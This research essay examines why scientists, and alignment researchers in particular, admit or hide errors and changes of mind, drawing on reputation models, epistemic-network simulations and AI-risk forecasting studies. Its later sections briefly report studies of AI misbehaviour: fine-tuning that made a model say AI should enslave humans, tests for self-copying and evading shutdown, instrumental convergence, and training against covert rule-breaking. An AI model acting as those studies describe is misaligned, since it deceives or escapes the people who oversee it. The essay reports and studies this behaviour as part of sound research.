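Admission raises the author's reputation whenever β is greater than α. If an author with a reputation of 0.7 admits an honest mistake with an α of 1.2, their reputation rises to 0.83 when β is 2.5. When β is 1, both types are equally likely to report, and the author's reputation falls to 0.66, as it would if someone else had reported the mistake. For a more damning error with an α of 4 and a β of 2.5, the author's reputation falls to 0.59, compared with 0.37 without any credit for coming forward.

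None of the citation studies measures β. The vignette experiments give a rough idea of how it compares with α, at least for mild errors. Researcher X's ratings rose after X published a failure to replicate X's own result, as they would if β were greater than α. The German psychologist who expressed doubts about his old study did no better or worse than one who said nothing, as would happen if α and β were about equal.

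The model also gives a reason to follow Rebecca Willén's advice to disclose questionable practices soon. When nearly everyone tried several analyses and reported the best, p-hacking barely distinguished unreliable researchers from reliable ones, so α was close to 1. An author who admits having p-hacked in 2005 can still benefit from this. α is higher for someone who admits having p-hacked last year, because careful researchers now avoid the practice after more than a decade of warnings.

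The model also gives numbers for the choice between admission and silence. Suppose β is 1, so admission earns no credit, and the honest mistake has an α of 1.2. Admission then lowers the author's reputation from 0.70 to 0.66, a loss of about 0.04. If the author stays silent and someone exposes the error, colleagues may conclude that the author hid it and treat it as misconduct, with an α of 4. The author's reputation then falls to 0.37, a loss of about 0.33. Silence is therefore worse on average if the chance of exposure is more than about 12% (0.04 divided by 0.33).

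This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Case | Chance of exposure above which admission is better |
|---|---|
| Reputation 0.7, and exposure looks like misconduct (α = 4) | 12% |
| The same, but reputation 0.95 | 8% |
| The same, but reputation 0.3 | 18% |
| Reputation 0.7, and exposure looks only somewhat suspicious (α = 2) | 25% |
| Reputation 0.7, and exposure looks like an honest mistake (α = 1.2) | Never better |

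The last row is more realistic than it may seem. Colleagues will treat an exposed error as misconduct only if they learn that the author knew about it. If a stranger had found the bug in Julia Strand's program, nothing in the code would have shown that she had found it first. Her colleagues would have seen an honest mistake, and she would have lost no more by staying silent until then than by confessing.

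P-hacking is different, because the author must have known about it, but outsiders can seldom discover it. Strangers usually can't both find an error and tell whether the author knew about it, so a purely selfish author has little to fear from silence. The danger comes mainly from people who know what the author knew, such as co-authors, students and anyone with access to the laboratory's records.

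Fear of exposure is therefore a weak reason to admit most errors, and the reputational case for admission depends mainly on whether β exceeds α. If it doesn't, an author who admits an error usually makes a sacrifice, though perhaps a small one.

Careers also don't suffer in proportion to lost reputation, although the calculation assumes they do. If an employer hires only candidates whose reputation is at least 0.68, an author who admits the error is certain to lose the job, while one who stays silent loses it only if somebody exposes the error before the decision. A doctoral student applying for jobs this year may care little about exposure in ten years. Junior researchers could therefore have good selfish reasons to stay silent even if admission does very little harm on average. If admission would instead raise the student's reputation to 0.83, the same cutoff gives the student a reason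 to admit the error before applying.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

Colleagues may also think less of a scientist who changes position, since they expect capable people to get things right the first time. Economists have studied this mostly in managers and advisers. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over several periods and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, because a bold move suggests that the information is good. Later the manager becomes too reluctant to change the investments in response to new information, because a change would suggest that the earlier choices were wrong. A researcher with the same motives would make strong claims early in a career and then defend them for too long.

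Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested whether people treat consistency as a sign of skill. They asked 64 participants to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Both texts contained 233, and everyone knew that the two counts were equal. Another 32 participants each chose one of two estimators to perform a third task, and earned more if that person's estimate was accurate. They saw only how far apart each estimator's first two answers were.

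Of those 32, 75% chose the more consistent estimator. People whose two answers were no more than 5 letters apart had about a 70% chance of selection, compared with 22% for people whose answers were more than 31 apart. The estimators expected this, and their answers differed by an average of 17 letters, compared with 54 in a control group of 72 people who were not up for selection.

In the control group, more consistent people were also more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable guide to skill. Among people competing for selection, the relationship disappeared. Weak estimators could match their second answer to their first as easily as strong ones could, so the selectors relied on a signal that no longer indicated skill. In the journal version, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), Falk and Zimmermann conclude that consistency is associated with skill, and that people act consistently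 because others value it.

Their pea-counting experiment is closer to a published author's situation. Participants had to estimate the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Some wrote down an estimate and showed it to the experimenter, while others only looked at the bowl. They then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615. Those who had committed themselves made less use of this information and earned less money as a result. The experimenter had no power to hire or promote anyone, so even a slight public commitment seems to make people reluctant to change their minds.

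These experiments may exaggerate what scientists lose by changing their minds. In the letter-counting task, no new evidence arrived between the two estimates, so a large difference could only mean that the person was imprecise. The people choosing also had no other information to use. A scientist who changes position can usually explain why, and colleagues can judge whether the reason is good.

Li (2005), in *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, shows that changing one's mind can be a sign of ability. In this model, an adviser gives a first report and then a final one, and the truth comes out afterwards. Able advisers have better information than mediocre ones at each stage, and their information may also improve faster. A mediocre adviser whose second piece of information conflicts with the first is tempted to stick to the original report, hoping it was right. An able adviser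 trusts the new information more and follows it.

This can reverse what a change of mind signals, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that able advisers' first impressions are right 60% of the time and their second impressions 90% of the time. The two will conflict in 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of cases. A mediocre adviser whose first impression is no better than a coin toss will have conflicting impressions half the time. If everyone reported honestly, a change of mind would therefore be a slight sign of mediocrity. But if mediocre advisers hide more than about a sixth of their changes while able advisers report all of theirs, able advisers will report changes more often, and a reported change becomes a sign of ability.

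Li's result holds only if able advisers' information improves faster and the person receiving the reports has a lot to gain from knowing which advisers are accurate. If the decision would be the same whoever gave the report, consistency remains the better sign. The truth must also come out eventually, so that sticking to a wrong answer is risky, and in much of alignment research it may not come out for years. Li also considers asking advisers for a single report at the end, which removes the temptation to look consistent but loses their early information. Researchers who publish as they go face that temptation with every paper.

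Rewarding admission could stop it from indicating honesty, just as consistency in the letter-counting experiment stopped indicating skill once people had a reason to fake it. If colleagues, employers and prize committees praise authors for admitting errors, unreliable authors will start admitting small, harmless ones too, and β will fall towards 1. Colleagues can guard against this by giving more credit to authors who withdraw a finding that their reputation depended on, since an unreliable author has much less reason to imitate that.

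## Whether a field needs authors to correct themselves

Even if authors lost nothing by admitting errors, the practice would be worth encouraging only if it helped other researchers. The second premise is that it does, beyond what critics and replicators would achieve on their own. Some philosophers of science have given reasons to doubt this, arguing that a field can do well even if its members cling to their theories or publish conclusions they don't believe.

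### What an author can add

Rohrer and colleagues start with the fact that researchers know things about their own studies that readers don't. For example, one of the measures Rickard Carlsson left out of his stereotype paper was a test of general attitudes. Its scores correlated highly with those of his new tests, which undermined his claim to have developed a completely new measure. Nobody could have found this by checking the published statistics.

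Even when a paper reports a decision, readers may not be able to tell what prompted it. Richard Lucas reported excluding participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, and he still finds the reason compelling. But he says he would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had turned out as he wanted.

Correction by outsiders also takes more work. A sceptic may have to reconstruct the methods from a short description, ask for data that authors often refuse to share, recalculate the statistics, and run a replication, which can be expensive or impossible. Rohrer and colleagues expect self-correction to help researchers choose what to replicate, though not to replace replication. Scientists have published more than 30 million articles since 1965 and can't test them all.

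Their last reason is that authors are biased in favour of their own findings, so when they doubt one anyway, the evidence against it is probably strong. Suppose that half of a field's findings are true, and that an impartial reader doubts 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones, while the authors doubt only 30% of the false ones and 3% of the true ones. The probability that a finding is true then falls from 50% to 20% if the impartial reader doubts it, and to 9% if its author does. The same bias means that an author's silence is not very reassuring, because a finding that its author doesn't doubt still has only a 58% chance of being true.

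Self-correction works best when the author's doubt rests on something readers don't already know. If an author loses confidence because of two failed replications that everyone has read, readers who treat the change of mind as additional evidence are counting much of the same evidence twice.

Hidden flaws do the most damage when readers don't allow for them. *Long run consequence of p-hacking* (2024) models researchers who arrive one at a time and add evidence about which of two theories is true. In this model, p-hacking slightly raises each project's chance of success. Even a small amount can stop the community from learning the truth if the rewards for informative results are too strong, but it does no harm at low intensity with suitable incentives. Readers who know that p-hacking is common can discount every paper a little, but they need the authors' help to know which papers to discount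 more.

Disclosure also has to reach people. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same year, journal and field that had as many citations. Highly cited papers lost the most citations after retraction and tended to lose a larger share, although some of the differences in share weren't significant. This fits an earlier model in which people pass on news of a retraction only to those who have heard the original claim.

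In that model, retractions work better after a delay, once the claim has spread. Authors would be mistaken to wait for this reason, because others may build on the error in the meantime. The model also leaves out notices attached to the article, which reach new readers at the same time as the claim.

### Good groups with bad members

Rohrer and colleagues concede that a field may not need individual self-correction to correct itself in the long run. They cite *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011), which argues that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals a rational one. If so, a habit that would be a fault in a lone scientist, such as refusing to give up a theory, might not harm a field.

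In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which of several theories to work on. How well each attempt succeeds depends partly on chance, and scientists see their own results and those of their closest colleagues. A scientist counts as successful if their probability of choosing the best theory approaches 100% as the work continues.

A method that succeeds for a lone scientist can fail in a group. Suppose a scientist usually works on the theory with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. In round n, the probability of a random pick is 1/n for a scientist working alone, but 1/n² for one who also sees a colleague's results and so feels better informed. The lone scientist's expected number of random picks is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so every theory eventually gets a fair test. With a colleague, the expected number is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65,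 so the two may stop exploring while the wrong theory is ahead.

The reverse case is closer to self-correction. Each scientist has a favourite theory, works on it with probability 1/n, and otherwise works on whichever theory has the best record. A lone scientist of this kind can get stuck, because he or she only tries the favourite and the current leader. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, every theory keeps getting tested. The best one eventually builds the best record, and news of its success spreads from colleague to colleague. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues think much research on human concepts works this way, with psychologists who favour one theory but will adopt another if the evidence is compelling.

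This group can tolerate partisan members because they see one another's true results. Suppose theory A works 50% of the time and theory B works 60% of the time, but A's supporters leave half of their failures unpublished. For every 100 attempts, readers see 50 successes and 25 failures, so A appears to work 67% of the time. Further research reported in the same way makes readers more certain of the wrong answer. The independence thesis therefore doesn't justify keeping a programming error or an unreported analysis private.

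The theorems also describe what scientists eventually do, not what they believe or how long they take. Rohrer and colleagues claim only that self-correction makes the process more efficient, which is compatible with a field eventually succeeding without it. Individual and group success are not completely independent either. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that if every member of a group uses a method that works whatever the other scientists do, the group succeeds too.

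*The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu, 2024) accepts the thesis in theory but urges scepticism about real cases in which irrational people supposedly make up a rational group. Its main example is the information cascade, in which people follow others' earlier choices instead of their own information. Rich and Liu argue that this can be better understood as a form of cooperation.

### The use of stubbornness

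Kevin Zollman, one of the philosophers behind the independence thesis, had given a more specific defence of stubbornness in 2010. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9%, without knowing which is which. In each round, every scientist tries the method they currently think is better 1,000 times and shares the results with colleagues. They then update their estimates by Bayes' rule. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better method.

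Groups in which everyone saw all the results did worse than groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two others. When everyone saw an unlucky run with the better method, the whole group could drop it, and then nobody produced the data that would have exposed the mistake.

Stubbornness can prevent this. Each scientist starts with an opinion worth α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, so after s real successes in n trials the estimate is

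(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Suppose the better method succeeds only 480 times in 1,000 trials. A result at least this bad has about a one-in-ten chance of occurring. An open-minded scientist with α = β = 2 then estimates the method's success rate at 48.0%, while a stubborn one with α = β = 3,000 estimates it at 49.7%. If both estimate the other method's success rate at 49%, the open-minded scientist switches to it and the stubborn one keeps using the better method.

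When Zollman gave the scientists very strong opinions, the fully connected groups became the most reliable. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed at the end. He concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for each to get a fair test and then ends in agreement. If authors publicly abandoned their ideas at the first serious doubt, a field might lose that variety too soon.

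Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual account, this ended research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed decades later that one species causes most of them. However, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) searched 162 articles on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study and found only four that mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Researchers had largely abandoned the idea already. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find, and they consider models like Zollman's exploratory.

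*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that the advantage of seeing fewer results can disappear when the success rates or group size change. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares five ways to avoid settling too early, one of which is reducing communication.

The broader idea has held up better. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that personal inertia, imperfect communication and sparse networks can all help a group by keeping more solutions under consideration. In Wu's simulations in *Better than best* (2024), groups whose members sometimes passed over the best solution they knew of could outperform groups whose members always adopted it. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports that simulated communities lost variety,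 and with it the ability to explore new theories, when their members strongly preferred theories that appeared successful.

Disclosing a flaw can restore variety, though, when a false finding has discouraged people from trying an approach, and the finding's author is well placed to do it. Palmer had used a stain that shows the ulcer bacterium poorly, although he cited a study that had warned about the method. If he had later said publicly that his negative result was unreliable, he would have given other researchers a reason to look again.

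Authors can also lower their stated confidence in an idea and keep working on it. Zollman's simulated scientists can't do this, because they always use the method they think is better. A real researcher might give an idea a 10% chance of success and still pursue it, because nobody else is doing so and the benefit would be large if it worked.

In a recent model, hearing how confident their colleagues were helped scientists change their minds. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated 24 scientists who kept in mind both the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the oxygen theory. Partway through, the evidence shifted to favour oxygen, but only four scientists could see this clearly. When the scientists told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, the other 20 came to accept the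 oxygen theory. When they shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the 20 had not fully accepted it after 600 rounds, and they moved towards it more slowly than scientists who shared nothing.

A published paper usually reports what its authors concluded at the time, but not how confident they are now. In the model, this missing information can matter a good deal to people with little evidence of their own.

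The four well-informed scientists favoured the theory that fitted the new evidence, but a respected author who is wrongly pessimistic could influence people in the same way. Hallgren and colleagues did not test whether a community benefits from continued work on an unpopular theory. An author who gives an idea a 10% chance may keep working on it, while students choose other topics and funders withdraw. Zollman's worry therefore still applies to public changes of mind about whole research programmes, especially in small fields where a few people have a lot of influence. Authors can reduce the risk by saying what changed their minds and whether they think someone should continue the work.

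### Publishing what one doesn't believe

Readers learn something from an author's loss of belief in a claim only if they had reason to think the author believed it. Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that scientists may properly publish conclusions they never believed. They imagine Zahra, a scientist who reaches a bold new hypothesis by the best methods of her field. She knows that the existing research, on balance, doesn't support it, and she doesn't fully believe it herself. She argues for it in print anyway, and later work proves her wrong. They think she behaved exactly as a scientist should.

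Their real example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 he argued in a series of papers that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most of the evidence was against him. In 1910 he told a colleague privately that this was only the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". A 1912 experiment ruled out his theory by showing that crystals diffract X-rays as they would a wave. But his dispute with Charles Barkla had stimulated useful research, and both men later won Nobel Prizes.

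Dang and Bright argue that science advances by dividing its labour among people who pursue conflicting ideas, most of which turn out to be false. Scientists who know this have good reason to doubt their own latest result. If they could publish only what they believed, they would have to either stay silent or think themselves exceptional.

Even if this is right, authors must still follow proper methods. Dang and Bright propose that a conclusion is fit to publish if the new study, properly conducted, and the earlier literature that the field expects authors to consult would justify the author in believing it. Julia Strand's programming error and Stefan Schmukle's choice of one correlation out of four undermine that justification. Readers need to know about such flaws whatever the authors believed.

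Dang and Bright also argue only that scientists may publish claims they don't fully believe. Bragg did nothing wrong by publishing a theory he only half believed, but it doesn't follow that physicists would have been worse off if he had printed what he wrote in his letter. Barkla would still have had the same experiments to explain. Dang and Bright accept that scientists could hedge their conclusions or present them as candidates for further study, but they don't explore this option.

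They also limit their argument to what scientists tell each other, and hold statements to policymakers and the public to a different standard. This distinction is hard to maintain when one document reaches all these audiences, as a forum post or a company's technical report can. An outsider who reads a confident conclusion will probably assume the author believes it, and may act on it.

### When there is no hidden data

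The case for self-correction is weaker for theoretical work. A psychologist who p-hacked knows something that readers cannot see, but a theorist's premises and reasoning are mostly in the paper. If a premise is false or a step doesn't follow, a critic can show this without the author's help.

Theorists do have some inside knowledge. They may have found counterexamples and left them out, tried and failed to prove a stronger result, or adopted a premise mainly because the conclusion needed it. Withholding this information is like leaving an analysis unreported, and disclosing it would save readers work in the same way. An author may also know which step is weakest, and saying so could keep a critic from spending weeks on the wrong one.

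Often, though, a theorist changes position because of an argument that anyone could have made. The argument is then more useful to readers than the news that it persuaded the theorist. An announcement of the change without the argument is still some evidence, because it goes against the theorist's interest, but colleagues can't check it and may give it too much weight if the theorist is famous.

In Zollman's model, a community that keeps both methods in use eventually learns from the results which is better. Much of alignment theory concerns systems that don't exist yet, so researchers have few such results to learn from. If a prominent theorist's change of mind leads others to drop a promising idea, they may see little later evidence that would bring them back to it. Staying silent after privately losing faith in a bad idea is also risky, because the people still working on it may have just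 as little evidence to warn them. If the theorist publishes the reasons along with the change of mind, colleagues can check those reasons for themselves.

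## Decisive tests and why alignment claims seldom get one

The fifth premise is that alignment research is similar enough to psychology for the lesson to apply. One difference is how authors learn they were wrong. Julia Strand, for example, found a bug that had reversed her result. An alignment theorist who writes about machines nobody has built may never get such clear evidence of a mistake.

A decisive test is an observation that both sides of a dispute agreed beforehand would settle the question, or nearly so. They have to agree first because the losing side can nearly always find fault with a test afterwards. How much a result settles depends on its likelihood ratio. If someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, evidence with a ratio of 20 against it lowers their confidence to 5%, while a ratio of 1.5 lowers it only to 40%.

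In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues note that many scientific disputes stay unresolved. They define adversarial collaboration as a process in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together.

### What a failed replication leaves open

No prediction follows from a theory alone. A psychologist who predicts that an expansive posture raises testosterone also assumes that the hormone test is accurate, that participants hold the posture properly, and that nothing else in the laboratory cancels the effect. If testosterone doesn't rise, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, and call the extra beliefs auxiliary assumptions. When a replication fails in psychology, defenders of the original finding often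 blame a "hidden moderator", an unnoticed difference between the two studies that changes the effect.

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought this was a chronic problem in his field. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as personality and social psychology, are rarely refuted or confirmed, and that people instead lose interest in them and move on.

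A made-up example shows how much an auxiliary assumption can matter. Suppose three researchers are each 70% confident that an effect is real. They agree that a replication would fail 10% of the time if the effect is real and the replication is a fair test of it, and 95% of the time otherwise. They disagree only about whether this replication is a fair test.

| Confidence that the test is fair | Likelihood ratio of a failure, against the effect | Confidence in the effect after a failure |
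|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | 20% |
| 80% | 3.5 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 56% |

All three reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs, yet one now thinks the effect is probably false and another still thinks it is probably real. Replicators therefore ask the original authors to comment on the plan before data collection begins.

In psychology, the closest thing to a decisive test is a large replication run jointly by many laboratories. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured how much these replications change psychologists' minds. The study analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that such projects were about to test, and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. A year or more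 later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates.

McDiarmid compared these with a Bayesian model that combined each person's starting belief with the replication, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. The table shows the average probability that an effect was more than trivial.

| Direction in which the model moved | Before | After | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63% | 28% | 5% |
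| Up | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially in the right direction, but by much less than the model implied. Judging by these averages, they treated an unfavorable result as having a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with about 31 under the model.

Participants' distrust of the replications, which the model doesn't account for, explains some of this shortfall. But even when participants rated a replication as high in quality and very close to the original, they ended at 17%, compared with 4% for the model. McDiarmid found little sign of bad faith. Participants who had predicted their reactions changed their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted, and those who had believed strongly in an effect did not clearly become more critical of the replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result. People who scored higher on intellectual humility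 changed their beliefs slightly more.

Participants who most wanted a finding to hold up lost more confidence when it failed, partly because they had started with more. Among people with equal starting beliefs, the more invested ones changed their minds slightly less. But nearly all participants must have been judging other people's work, so the study doesn't show how much authors change their minds when the failed finding is their own.

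### Three classes of alignment claim

Alignment researchers make claims that differ greatly in how soon anyone could show them to be wrong.

| Class | Example | What could count against it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured result on a present model | Training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations | Repeating the training and not finding the effect | Days to months |
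| The promise of a method | Studying the inner workings of neural networks will help prevent disaster | Repeated failure on problems that simpler methods solve | Years, with room for dispute |
| A prediction about future systems | Advanced AI will tend to seek power, whatever its goals | Advanced systems that pursue varied goals without seeking power | After such systems exist |

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. Another team can repeat the experiment, and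 a coding error in it would be much like Strand's.

The claim about mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks from the inside, is harder to test. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, lists it among the research directions that most excited them. If an interpretability tool misses a fault that researchers planted in a model, its supporters can reply that the tool is immature or that the planted fault is unlike natural ones. They may be right, since many useful methods work badly at first. An author can lose faith in such a method over several years without finding an error in an earlier paper.

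Researchers can often check parts of a prediction about future systems early. In 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems that automate AI research, improve rapidly and put humanity at risk. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) re-evaluated the scenario's predictions and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. This is a useful check on the pace of progress, but it provides little evidence about whether the systems at the end of the scenario would have the dangerous goals described there, which is the part that matters most to alignment research.

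### Losing confidence a little at a time

Suppose a researcher publishes an argument about future AI systems and is 80% confident in its conclusion. Over the next few years, four independent pieces of evidence appear, such as an experiment on a small model or a colleague's objection, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against the conclusion.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by 1.5, so they fall to 2.67, 1.78, 1.19 and 0.79. As probabilities, these are 73%, 64%, 54% and 44%. A single observation with a ratio of 20 would have divided the odds by 20 and lowered the researcher's confidence from 80% to 17%.

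Colleagues would expect the researcher to respond to the observation that lowers their confidence to 17%. None of the four small steps needs an announcement. The largest lowers confidence by only ten points, and at each step the researcher can truthfully say that little has changed since the last one. The final step crosses 50%, but a drop from 54% to 44% is no more important than the one from 64% to 54%. Yet after all four steps, people who read the original argument still think the researcher is 80% confident, when the true figure is 44%.

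In the Loss-of-Confidence survey, 68% of the researchers who had kept their doubts private said they were not sure enough to speak. The researcher in this example could say the same at every stage, and would still be close to evenly split after four pieces of evidence. The researcher would also have almost no selfish motive to admit an error before a critic exposed it, because no critic could show when the researcher should have changed position.

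Evidence that accumulates slowly can still be strong. Eight independent pieces with a ratio of 1.5 together outweigh a single observation with a ratio of 20, and would take the researcher from 80% to 14%. Two experiments on the same model, or two objections that rest on the same assumption, should count for less than two independent pieces.

People may also give each piece too little weight. If the researcher discounted small pieces of evidence in the same proportion as the psychologists in McDiarmid's study discounted bad news from large replications, four pieces would lower their confidence only to about 67%. The study didn't test small pieces of evidence, so this figure is a guess. Small results may also be easier to miss than a large one, so someone who underreacts to them might never sit down to reconsider.

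### Looking for a test by 2030

The most determined search for decisive tests about advanced AI took place in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in the subject. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and two were experts.

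The sceptics and the concerned group spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who became less worried, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

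The participants' main task was to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example of an ideal question, Alice thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. But both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only because Bob thinks such growth is much more likely, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely.

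The participants found nothing close to this. Among more than 30 questions, one of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

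Opponents disagreed about which side this result would favour, so it could not settle their dispute. The median sceptic would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities. Some concerned participants would also become more worried, but others would become less worried, because the discovery might prompt governments to act or show that testing works.

Each participant also had a question that they found most informative. For a typical concerned participant who began with a 25% probability of catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues compare it to a question with a 20% chance of lowering that probability to 6.2% (a likelihood ratio of about 5) and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7% (a ratio of about 1.3). So even the best question such a person could find would probably produce another small step, like those in the example above.

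Some results that sound important would not have changed the view of the median participant in either group at all. One example was at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations, by 2030, of instrumental convergence in different kinds of AI model. Instrumental convergence is the supposed tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. One person thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another asked, "Who's judging what counts". Both objections concern the auxiliary assumption that a demonstration in a present model is a fair test of the claim about future ones.

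The choice of judge also affected the question of whether there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The concerned side would pick the panel to decide this. If the panel said yes, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 2%, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

For the concerned group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own probability of catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would put the risk at 6% if it happened. The sceptics would ignore such an announcement, but they cared more than the concerned group did about whether superforecasters changed their minds.

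This is good evidence for the second premise, that publishing changes of mind helps the field. In a field with few decisive tests, a trusted colleague's change of mind may be among the most informative evidence researchers expect to see. But if the five researchers partly defer to one another, three announcements could provide little more evidence than one.

Rosenberg and colleagues give several reasons why their questions had so little effect, including the long gap between 2030 and 2100. Another is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages to 0.1%. The participants may also have missed better questions. The study was small, and most of its forecasts took no more than ten minutes each.

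### Forecasts that have come due

If no single result can settle a dispute about 2100, a record of accurate short-term forecasts might at least show whom to trust. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should count in favour of its views on 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, offers some evidence. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters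 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Taken alone, the Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. But forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions were not noticeably more or less worried about long-term risks. This is an imprecise test, because many of the questions were about other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen. It also can't show who is right about alignment, since a person can foresee rapid progress and be wrong about its dangers.

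Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a newer survey, entirely about AI, in which 421 people predicted that year's developments. About half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and they were about as accurate as the rest, who expected this later. The typical forecast was close on most tests of AI ability, including a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), but far too low on the revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion predicted, $30.4 billion achieved).

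Epoch AI suggests why accurate forecasts may not favour either side. A person can expect the same test scores as other forecasters but doubt that the scores measure progress towards machines that replace workers. If AI then passes every test on schedule, that person has no reason to change position, because the scores don't test the auxiliary assumption they dispute.

People do change their minds without a decisive test, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated the effect they expected AI to have on society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months after their first answers, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This halved the gap between the groups, although 74% of participants changed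 their answer by no more than one point. The question was about how much AI will matter rather than whether it will do what people intend, so the result is weak evidence that disputes about alignment will narrow in the same way. It does show that opinions can converge through small revisions.

### A more experimental field

The difference from psychology may be shrinking. Several interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the AI safety community had relied too much on theoretical argument. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, with some changes. Two of them said researchers should focus on that possibility however likely it was, because they can study present models but not a design that nobody has invented.

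Experiments can now measure how models behave and also test whether some alignment methods work as promised. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. If it had stayed at 13%, the result would have counted against the method.

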